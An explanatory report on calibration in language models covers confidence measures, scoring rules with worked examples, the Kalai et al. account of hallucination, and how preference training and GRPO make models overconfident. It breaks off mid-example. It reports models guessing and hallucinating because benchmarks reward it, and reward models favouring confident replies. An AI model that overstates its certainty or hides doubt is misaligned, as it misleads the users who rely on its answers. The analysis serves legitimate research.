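# Capability, confidence and calibrated uncertainty in language models

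## What does it mean for a language model to be calibrated?

A language model is calibrated when its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. People judge weather forecasters by the same standard: it should rain on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. Users often cannot check a model's answers themselves, but if its confidence were trustworthy, they would know which answers need checking.

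Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that gives every answer 30% confidence and gets 30% of them right is calibrated. A model that gives every answer 100% confidence and gets 95% of them right is overconfident, because its average confidence exceeds its accuracy.

### Where the probabilities come from

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability may fall on "Paris", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The program picks one token, usually at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Training sets the probabilities, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it in two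 stages. In pretraining, developers run the model through billions or trillions of examples and adjust it to predict them better. The result is a base model, which continues text but has had no training as an assistant. Post-training is everything that comes after. It includes imitation of example answers, reinforcement learning from human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones. It also includes distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher model.

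### Three ways to obtain a confidence

A next-token probability is different from a confidence that an answer is true. Researchers have three main ways of deriving such a confidence from next-token probabilities.

Researchers can calculate a model's confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in its response. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, multiply the probabilities of all the tokens. That product shrinks as the response gets longer, so others, including Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, take the geometric mean instead. For an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.6. The method suits multiple-choice questions best, because the whole answer is a single letter. Free text is harder because a model can word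 the same answer in several ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that a model may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability of one belief is split among these wordings, so the probability of any single wording understates the model's confidence in that belief.

Measuring confidence by agreement among repeated answers avoids the wording problem. A researcher asks the model the same question many times, groups the replies by meaning and uses the largest group's share as the confidence. If seven of ten replies name the same city, the confidence is 70%. Semantic entropy, a related measure, captures how widely the replies spread over all the groups. The model's intrinsic uncertainty is how much its answers vary. The drawback of this method is that the model has to run many times to estimate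 its confidence in one answer.

The easiest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. The model writes a number, or a phrase such as "medium confidence", next to its answer. This is stated confidence, which most papers call verbalized confidence. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), an early study, compared it with two kinds of probability taken from tokens. The model produces "90%" the same way it produces "Paris", by predicting tokens, and nothing guarantees that the number reflects either of those probabilities.

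The three measures can disagree because one captures how probable a particular wording is, another how stable the meaning is from one run to the next, and the third which number is likely to appear at that point in the text. A model that repeats a popular misconception every time it gets the question scores 100% on agreement even though its answer is wrong.

How well calibrated a model appears also depends on the details of measurement. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, across five open models and four sets of questions. Moving from a bare question to the prompt that had originally produced the answer raised the average token confidence from 0.149 to 0.732. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change reversed whether token confidence or stated confidence looked better calibrated. Differences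 of this kind may partly explain why earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about which is better calibrated.

Another weakness of stated confidence is that it hardly varies. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small models from the Qwen2.5 family to state their confidence from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. Stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with the other signals they measured (0.086, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found the same clustering at high values in three newer models working on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of responses gave a confidence below 50%, and wrong answers as well as right ones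 had high values.

Miao and Ungar (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They found two patterns in the internal activity of three open models, one that predicts whether the model will be right and another that predicts the confidence it will state. The patterns were close to unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 on a scale where 1 means identical. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains information about whether it will be right but fails to use it when it states its confidence. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the largest ones.

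### Scoring a set of answers

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The usual citation is *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which predates today's language models. To compute the ECE, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

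The Brier score does not use bins. It is the average, over all answers, of the squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

In an invented example, a model answers ten questions and gets six right. It gives five of its answers 90% confidence, and four of those are right. It gives the other five 50% confidence, and two of those are right.

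| Answers | Confidence | Outcome | Squared difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9 | right (1) | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.9 | wrong (0) | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.5 | right (1) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.5 | wrong (0) | 0.25 | 0.75 |

For the ECE, the 90% bin has an accuracy of 80%, a gap of 0.10. The 50% bin has an accuracy of 40%, again a gap of 0.10. Each bin holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10. For the Brier score, the last column adds up to 2.10, and dividing by ten gives 0.21. The single confident error accounts for more than a third of that total. (Ten answers are far too few for a real estimate; one more right answer in either bin would move its accuracy by 20 points.)

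The Brier score, unlike the ECE, is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probability. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the forecaster reports c. The expected penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which simplifies to (c − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when c equals p. With p = 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.33 for reporting 0.9.

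Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, rather than its square, an honest report of 0.6 would receive an average penalty of 0.48 and a false claim of certainty only 0.40, so a model trained on it would learn to exaggerate. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper. Pretraining uses it on every token, which is one reason to expect a base model's token probabilities to be reasonably well calibrated.

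### Why calibration is not enough

Now suppose the model had given all ten answers 60% confidence. Six of the ten were right, so its confidence matches its accuracy and its ECE is zero. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone tell which four answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses a constant 60% to distinguish calibration from discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a study of models answering in African languages, makes the same point with a constant 30%.

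The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The ten-answer set has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong one does in 2, and 10 are ties, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. Yona and colleagues found that published values for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

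Here are the same ten answers under four ways of assigning confidence:

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five, 50% on five | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five, 40% on five | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 100% on right answers, 0% on wrong ones | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The useless constant has a better ECE than the original confidences but a worse Brier score, because the Brier score measures both calibration and resolution, which is how well the confidences sort answers into groups with different accuracy. The original confidences' Brier score of 0.21 is the penalty for always reporting the average (0.24), plus calibration error (0.01), minus resolution (0.04).

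In the third row, changing 90% to 80% and 50% to 40% fixes the calibration completely without changing the AUROC. Anyone with an answer key for a few hundred similar questions can make this kind of correction. But relabeling the two groups can't show which of the five "80%" answers is wrong, because the confidence scores don't contain that information. Discrimination is harder to achieve than calibration, and for most practical purposes it is the property that matters. A user who keeps only the 80% answers cuts the error rate from 40% to 20% but loses two right answers. If every answer had a confidence of 60%, the user would have no basis for keeping some answers and discarding others.

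This also happens in practice. Ghosh and colleagues had models state their confidence as one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and converted the labels to probabilities. On the 842 questions for which they had every signal, stated confidence had a better ECE than agreement among samples (0.033 against 0.068), but agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The models were right on only 28% of these questions, and stated confidence had a good ECE mostly because it stayed close to that average.

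AUROC can also make a confidence score look better than it is. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a simulated score that depends only on how hard the question is, not on the answer, yet reached an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.83. A respectable AUROC on a test that mixes easy and hard questions may therefore reflect only differences in difficulty, without showing that the score can distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

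### Numbers, refusals and hedges

A model can express doubt in three forms, and studies of "uncertainty" do not always measure the same one. A number such as 60% is the easiest to test, because researchers can collect enough answers given with that number and count how many are right.

Whether a model should abstain, for example by saying "I don't know", depends on the stakes as well as on its confidence. Ghosh and colleagues included a test in which a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0. Under those rules, answering beats passing on average only when confidence is above two thirds, so a model that is 60% sure should pass. If a wrong answer lost only 1 point, the same model should answer. We can therefore infer from an abstention at most that confidence fell below some threshold, and we don't see the answer the model would have given, which might have been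 right. The models they tested did not apply any such threshold consistently. Of the replies that stated a confidence of 90 or more, 26.8% were to questions the same model passed on in the points test, although with a true 90% chance of being right, answering would have earned 0.7 points on average.

A hedge gives an answer and qualifies it in words, as in "I think it was 1987, but I'm not certain." People hedge this way with one another, but a hedge has no fixed probability, so researchers have to convert it to a number before they can score it. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of "I am not very sure", which a hand-written rule or a second model might convert to 0.3. Tao and colleagues used a second language model as the judge. Any error in the conversion then counts as an error by the model being tested.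 A model that hedges every answer, like one that always states 60% confidence, may be fair on average but doesn't show how likely any particular answer is to be right. Yona and colleagues want hedges to follow the model's intrinsic uncertainty about each answer, which they call faithful uncertainty.

### Capability and the tension with confidence

Capability here means accuracy on tasks or, where a study compares many models, a score on an index that merges many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into one scale. Neither measures confidence, but a change in either can still change measured calibration arithmetically. If a model states 95% confidence in every answer and its accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, its ECE drops from 0.35 to 0.05, even though it has learned nothing about when it is wrong. Ma and colleagues warn researchers who track ECE during training about this effect.

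Rewarding a model only for right answers may raise its confidence in all its answers, including the wrong ones, while rewarding doubt may make it withhold answers or get some wrong that it would otherwise have got right. Ma and colleagues saw both problems in Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. Rewarding correct solutions to mathematics problems raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and worsened its overconfidence. Two earlier methods that added a calibration term to the reward improved calibration, but they left the model less accurate than rewarding correctness alone did.

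The definitions allow a model to become better calibrated without becoming less accurate. In the ten-answer example, lowering 90% to 80% and 50% to 40% fixed the calibration without changing any answers. If better calibration does reduce accuracy, the reduction must come from what training does to the model.

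## Why does a model guess instead of saying it does not know?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an influential explanation of hallucinations, the plausible false statements that models present as fact. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They argue that pretraining produces such errors even when the training text contains none, and that the errors persist after post-training because developers judge models by tests on which guessing raises the score.

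### From writing statements to checking them

The proof links writing true statements to an easier task, telling true statements from false ones. Take a set of plausible statements, some valid and some erroneous, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Now build a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are |E| possible errors, the rule is to accept a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and to reject it otherwise. With |V| for the number of valid statements, Kalai and colleagues prove that

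error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model writes an error, and the misclassification rate is the share of the test it gets wrong. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the accepted statements' share of the training text and their share of the model's output.

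A model can misclassify statements in the test by accepting errors or by rejecting valid statements. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, and the model accepts an error only if its probability of writing that error is above 1/|E|, which is twice the error's share of the test. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

Now suppose the model rejects valid statements that make up 30% of the training text. Valid statements are half of the test, so this adds 15 percentage points to the misclassification rate. A calibrated model also puts 30% of its own probability on statements below the threshold. Each valid statement there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they hold at most |V|/|E|, which is very little. Nearly all of the 30% must therefore be on errors, which is again twice the 15 points.

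The bound is informative only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If δ were not zero, scaling the probabilities of all accepted statements up or down would improve the logarithmic score that pretraining optimizes, so a model flexible enough to make that adjustment should learn to do so. A small δ is a weaker condition than a low ECE because it concerns only one threshold.

### Birthdays and the singleton rate

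Unlike spelling, birthdays follow no pattern that a model can learn. Suppose a model is asked for a birthday that never appears in its training data, and it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all, including the true one, and gets half of the test wrong. With two valid replies (the true date and "I don't know"), 364 errors and a δ of zero, the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

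Kalai and colleagues estimate how often such questions come up using a method from Alan Turing. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If many people appear only once in the data, many others probably don't appear at all. Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), proved a similar bound this way, but its setting had no questions and no option to abstain.

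Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. This singleton rate of 20% means that about 20% of birthday questions from the same source will be about people missing from the data. A calibrated model will get nearly all of those questions wrong. The birthdays that appear once serve only to estimate how many such questions there are. After corrections for chance, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 18% minus δ, with 99% probability. The corrections are larger for smaller samples, and with 10,000 statements and the same singleton rate they bring the guaranteed minimum below zero.

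Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the floor on errors. A calibrated base model abstains about as often as the writers of that text did, but its gaps in knowledge differ from theirs.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) used controlled simulations to test how hallucination relates to the singleton rate. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% as the singleton rate grew. They also deliberately miscalibrated the model by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Both results fit the bound, which permits fewer errors when miscalibration (δ) is larger.

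The singleton rate doesn't account for every error. Most books and articles are mentioned several times online, yet models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. They explain counting mistakes in a similar way. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it processes tokens rather than letters, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted one.

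### The model that never answers

A model that replies "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) work through this case in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes of a lecture by Kalai. The model fails the classification test on nearly every valid statement, but its δ is close to 1 because its output looks nothing like the training text, so the bound allows an error rate of zero.

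The bound describes a trade-off between errors and δ, and it constrains models that imitate their training text closely. Hallucination is still avoidable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and abstains whenever neither can help. However, *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) proves that for some families of questions, a system that never errs may have to leave many unanswered.

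In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the Nature version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) conclude that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". This refers only to δ, and does not mean that honesty conflicts with calibration in the usual sense. A model that gives every birthday it has memorized with 99% confidence, is right 99% of the time, and says "I don't know" to the rest is both honest and well calibrated. If 20% of questions are about people it has never seen, and the training text always gave a date, its δ is about 0.2, just enough to cancel the floor. The proof does not rule out producing such a model through post-training.

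### Why a guess beats a blank

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even a random guess at someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Web search helps a model find more answers, but when the search fails, guessing still scores better on average than abstaining.

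The argument is strongest for multiple-choice questions, where a random pick has a fair chance of being right. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that for open questions, guessing improves the score only if the model has some information about the answer. Even a guess with no chance of being right scores the same as abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks that appeared on influential leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know": GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, the hardest problems in MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user scores 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors scores 5 or 6. "I don't know" may therefore score below a hallucination.

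*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's blog post about the paper, shows what accuracy can hide by comparing results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher than the newer model's, but it makes almost three times as many errors. Subtracting just 0.05 points for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

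For the Nature version, Kalai and colleagues reran both models and also tried telling them to make their best guess because only correct answers would earn credit. With this instruction, GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. By these figures, only about 9% of the extra answers were right, against 43% of those it gave without the instruction. GPT-5-mini had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong, but those abstentions did not raise its accuracy score.

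It is harder to establish whether grading causes hallucination. OpenAI concedes that evaluations don't cause it directly. The proposed indirect cause is that developers choose data, methods and models partly by benchmark scores, so a technique that replaces wrong answers with abstentions looks useless, or harmful if it also replaces a few right answers. RLVR could contribute more directly, since its standard form rewards abstention no more than a wrong answer. However, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating the two by experiment.

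### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average. This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when p is above the threshold.

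For a threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3, which the 2025 paper misprints as 2. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. Giving 0.75 points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive as the penalty of 3.

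Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and the SAT, the American college admission test, used to do it. Kalai and colleagues add that the model should be told the penalty, and that the main benchmarks should do this, not just special tests for hallucination. When the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores better if it is harsh, and a bold model scores better if it is mild. Stating the penalty lets a single model do best at every level by adjusting how often it abstains. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how confident a model should be before answering, so doing well on such a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

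### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

Language models abstain more when told that wrong answers lose points, but not enough. In the Nature version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with confidence thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. Telling them that a wrong answer would lose 1 point improved every model's score under that penalty, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4. Under penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

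The same experiment tested whether stated penalties would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Without a stated penalty, the safeguard reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, although it would have raised the model's score under a penalty of 1 from 0.43 to 0.52. With stated penalties, the safeguard helped at every penalty above zero. Results also improved at zero, but this is weaker evidence for the safeguard because the researchers replaced it there with a procedure that picks the better of the two answers.

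Other experiments found that models responded even less to penalties for wrong answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told 11 frontier models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, on questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. With a 100-point penalty, answering improves a model's expected score only if it is more than 99% confident. The models still almost never abstained, and as the penalty grew, their expected score soon fell below what they would have got by always abstaining.

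*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions under scoring rules that ranged from 8 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one to 1 point and −8. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a review of this work, the models refused to answer more often as the penalty grew but did not maximize their score. They chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected value. The review also describes models abstaining too often. In an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%.

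Models that fail these tests may still have a useful sense of their own uncertainty. In RiskEval, another experiment in the review, abstention hardly changed with the stated penalty, but results improved when the researchers, rather than the models, applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence. One team also found that an instruction to abstain changed behavior more than the size of the penalty did. A benchmark with stated penalties therefore tests both whether a model can follow a scoring rule and whether it can estimate its own uncertainty, and a poor score could result from failing at either.

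Training with the threshold in the prompt hasn't reliably solved the problem. The review cites one reinforcement learning experiment that left models' decisions insensitive to t. In another, a model trained on varying penalties responded only weakly to them, while models each trained on one penalty did better.

### Which benchmarks have adopted penalties?

Adoption of scoring that penalizes wrong answers has been limited. Anthropic reports a "net score" for its models, with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50% for answering. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions, also subtracts points for errors. *I-CALM* (2026) applies the idea outside benchmarks by stating the rewards and penalties in the prompts of models in use. But in September 2026, a year after the original paper, *The Missing "I Don't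 Know"* examined four of the most widely used benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, and found that none gave any credit for abstaining.

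## How does training for capability change a model's confidence?

Base models are usually well calibrated when they answer a question directly, and post-training often makes them overconfident. Pretraining penalizes a model for any probability it puts on the wrong next token. Preference training and reinforcement learning reward good answers, and their standard forms don't measure whether the model's confidence was justified.

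### Why predicting text produces calibration

Pretraining penalizes excess confidence because it uses the logarithmic score. Suppose a base model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on each of a set of questions, but only 60% of those answers are right. If we score only whether the top answer is right, the average penalty is 0.696. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the penalty to 0.673, so training pushes the model in that direction.

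This correction is easy when the answer is a single token, as in a multiple-choice test. In free text, the model would have to lower the probability of every wording of the answer at once. Nakkiran and colleagues worked out when to expect this. They group a model's possible replies by meaning and define its confidence, c, as the total probability of the most likely meaning. Let a be how often that meaning is correct on questions with confidence c. Now multiply the probability of every wording of the favorite answer by e^τ, where τ can be positive or negative, and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The average penalty changes by

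log(1 − c + c × e^τ) − a × τ

At τ = 0, the slope of this expression is c − a. If the model is overconfident, the slope is positive and a small negative τ reduces the penalty. If c equals a, no value of τ reduces it. In the example, the best adjustment multiplies the odds by 0.643, which lowers the confidence from 70% to 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings if and only if no adjustment of this kind, chosen separately for each level of confidence, would lower its loss.

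The theorem doesn't show that training will find the adjustment. The researchers assume that pretraining makes every easy improvement, which is plausible but unproven. An adjustment is easy only if the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how likely its answer is to have each meaning. A reply about the capital of France might begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The", so lowering the total probability of "Paris" answers means changing the probabilities of all three openings by the right amounts. To do this, the model needs to predict what it is likely to say, but it doesn't need to know the correct answer.

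The argument also applies only to questions that resemble the training text. It doesn't cover TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, because what people write about those subjects is often wrong, and a model that closely matches its training text can be confidently wrong too.

The same reasoning may explain why language models differ from the image classifiers in which researchers first documented overconfidence. Classifier developers often keep training as long as accuracy improves, even after the logarithmic penalty on new images starts to rise, whereas language model developers monitor the penalty and stop before it rises.

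### Testing the theory on base and post-trained models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used school-level mathematics problems (GSM8K), mostly competition-level mathematics problems (OpenMathInstruct), and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). They measured confidence by how much 50 replies to each question agreed, and checked whether the most common answer was right. They asked for replies as a word or phrase, as a full sentence or, for mathematics only, as step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer.

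Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated in all three styles, usually through overconfidence. On the competition problems, for example, the base version of Qwen3-8B had calibration errors of about 0.02 and 0.03 in the two direct styles, while the post-trained version's error was at least 0.126 in every style. (The measure is a smoothed version of the ECE.)

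Base models lost their calibration when they reasoned before answering, and Qwen3-8B's calibration error rose to 0.20. This fits the theory, because a model that has to work through a problem can't predict its final answer in advance. The base models tended to be underconfident. On the school problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but it often had only a modest lead. If 60% of the replies give the right answer, the confidence is 60%, while the accuracy of the most common answer is close to 100%. A user who saw just one of those replies would find it right about 60% of the time, so this underconfidence comes partly from scoring the most common answer. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on the school problems, but overconfident on the competition ones.

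The researchers also tested the proposed mechanism directly. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small add-on to reproduce, immediately after the question, the distribution of final answers that the model would give in each style. Calibration was poor where the add-on failed to learn this, which happened mainly in the reasoning style, but also when the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, answered in sentences.

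Among base models that answered directly, calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that larger base models were better calibrated, but they measured token probabilities rather than agreement on meaning. Among the overconfident post-trained models, calibration error correlated little with accuracy beyond the effect of an arithmetic limit, because a model that is right 90% of the time can be overconfident by at most 10 percentage points.

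### What preference training adds

Preference training teaches a model to produce replies that people, or models standing in for them, rate highly. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the model's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and clearly less so after post-training. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) offered one explanation. The reward models they examined, which developers train on comparisons between replies and then use to score new ones, tended to give higher scores to replies that stated high confidence, regardless of their quality. A model trained to maximize these scores would therefore learn to state high confidence.

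Nakkiran and colleagues separate the stages more cleanly by following one 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral-7B, through post-training. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. This stage uses the same logarithmic penalty as pretraining, so the theory predicts that the model can stay calibrated. The second stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones without using a separate reward model. The base and fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated.

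This suggests that the training objective matters more than whether a model has become an assistant, though the evidence comes from only one family of models. The theory implies only that the usual reason to expect calibration no longer applies after preference training, not that such training must harm calibration. The bias that Leng and colleagues described can't be the whole explanation, because it concerns a model's stated confidence. The Mistral comparison measured agreement among repeated answers, which can rise even if the model never states its confidence.

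### What happens when a program rewards correct answers

In RLVR, a program rather than a person judges the answers, so human preference for confident replies doesn't affect the reward. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, and each gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that solution. If two of eight solutions are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, regardless of how confident the model was.

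In the GRPO run by Ma and colleagues that pushed Qwen3-8B's average confidence above 0.98, confidence also became more uniform, with its variance falling from 0.006 to about 0.001. To track overconfidence, they used the positive calibration error (PCE), which follows the formula for the ECE but counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362. These are their averages over five sets of mathematics problems, with confidence measured in two ways:

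| Confidence measure | Stage | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities | after GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence | after GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

The ECE improved for both token probabilities and stated confidence because accuracy rose by about 11 points. The PCE worsened for token probabilities but improved for stated confidence. Whether RLVR increases overconfidence therefore depends on which confidence measure and which error metric one uses.

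The PCE figures also don't fit the published formula. Under that formula, the PCE adds up only some of the ECE's terms, so it can't exceed the ECE, yet it does in several of the results. This could have happened if the researchers averaged over only the overconfident answers. If so, the remaining overconfident answers became more overconfident even as the total error fell.

The token confidences are surprisingly high. Ma and colleagues describe a product of probabilities, but the tokens would need an average probability of 99.998% for that product to reach 0.98 over 1,000 tokens. The figures are probably averages per token instead.

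The fall in AUROC is more worrying because it means confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. By the end, the AUROC was 0.532, little better than chance. But GRPO raised the AUROC on each of three sets of programming problems, for example from 0.659 to 0.788 on one version of LiveCodeBench.

### Does rewarding correctness force a model to be certain?

Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence is built into the objective. They claim that without an added term that encourages variety, any optimal solution puts all the probability on a single correct response. This claim is too strong. The expected reward for a question is the total probability of all correct responses, so a model that splits its probability 50/30/20 among three correct responses scores 1, the same as a model that always gives the first. Their proof relies on the fact that a problem of this kind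 always has an optimum at a corner, where one response has all the probability. But any split of the probability among correct responses is also optimal, as they acknowledge in the detailed proof in their appendix.

If models narrow to a few responses in practice, the cause must be the course of training. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has two correct solutions to a problem, with probabilities of 60% and 20%, and wrong solutions make up the other 20%. The model holds one adjustable score for each of the three options and turns the scores into probabilities with the usual exponential formula. The standard update changes each score by its option's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, which is 0.8:

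- common correct solution: 0.6 × (1 − 0.8) = +0.12
- rare correct solution: 0.2 × (1 − 0.8) = +0.04
- wrong solutions: 0.2 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.16

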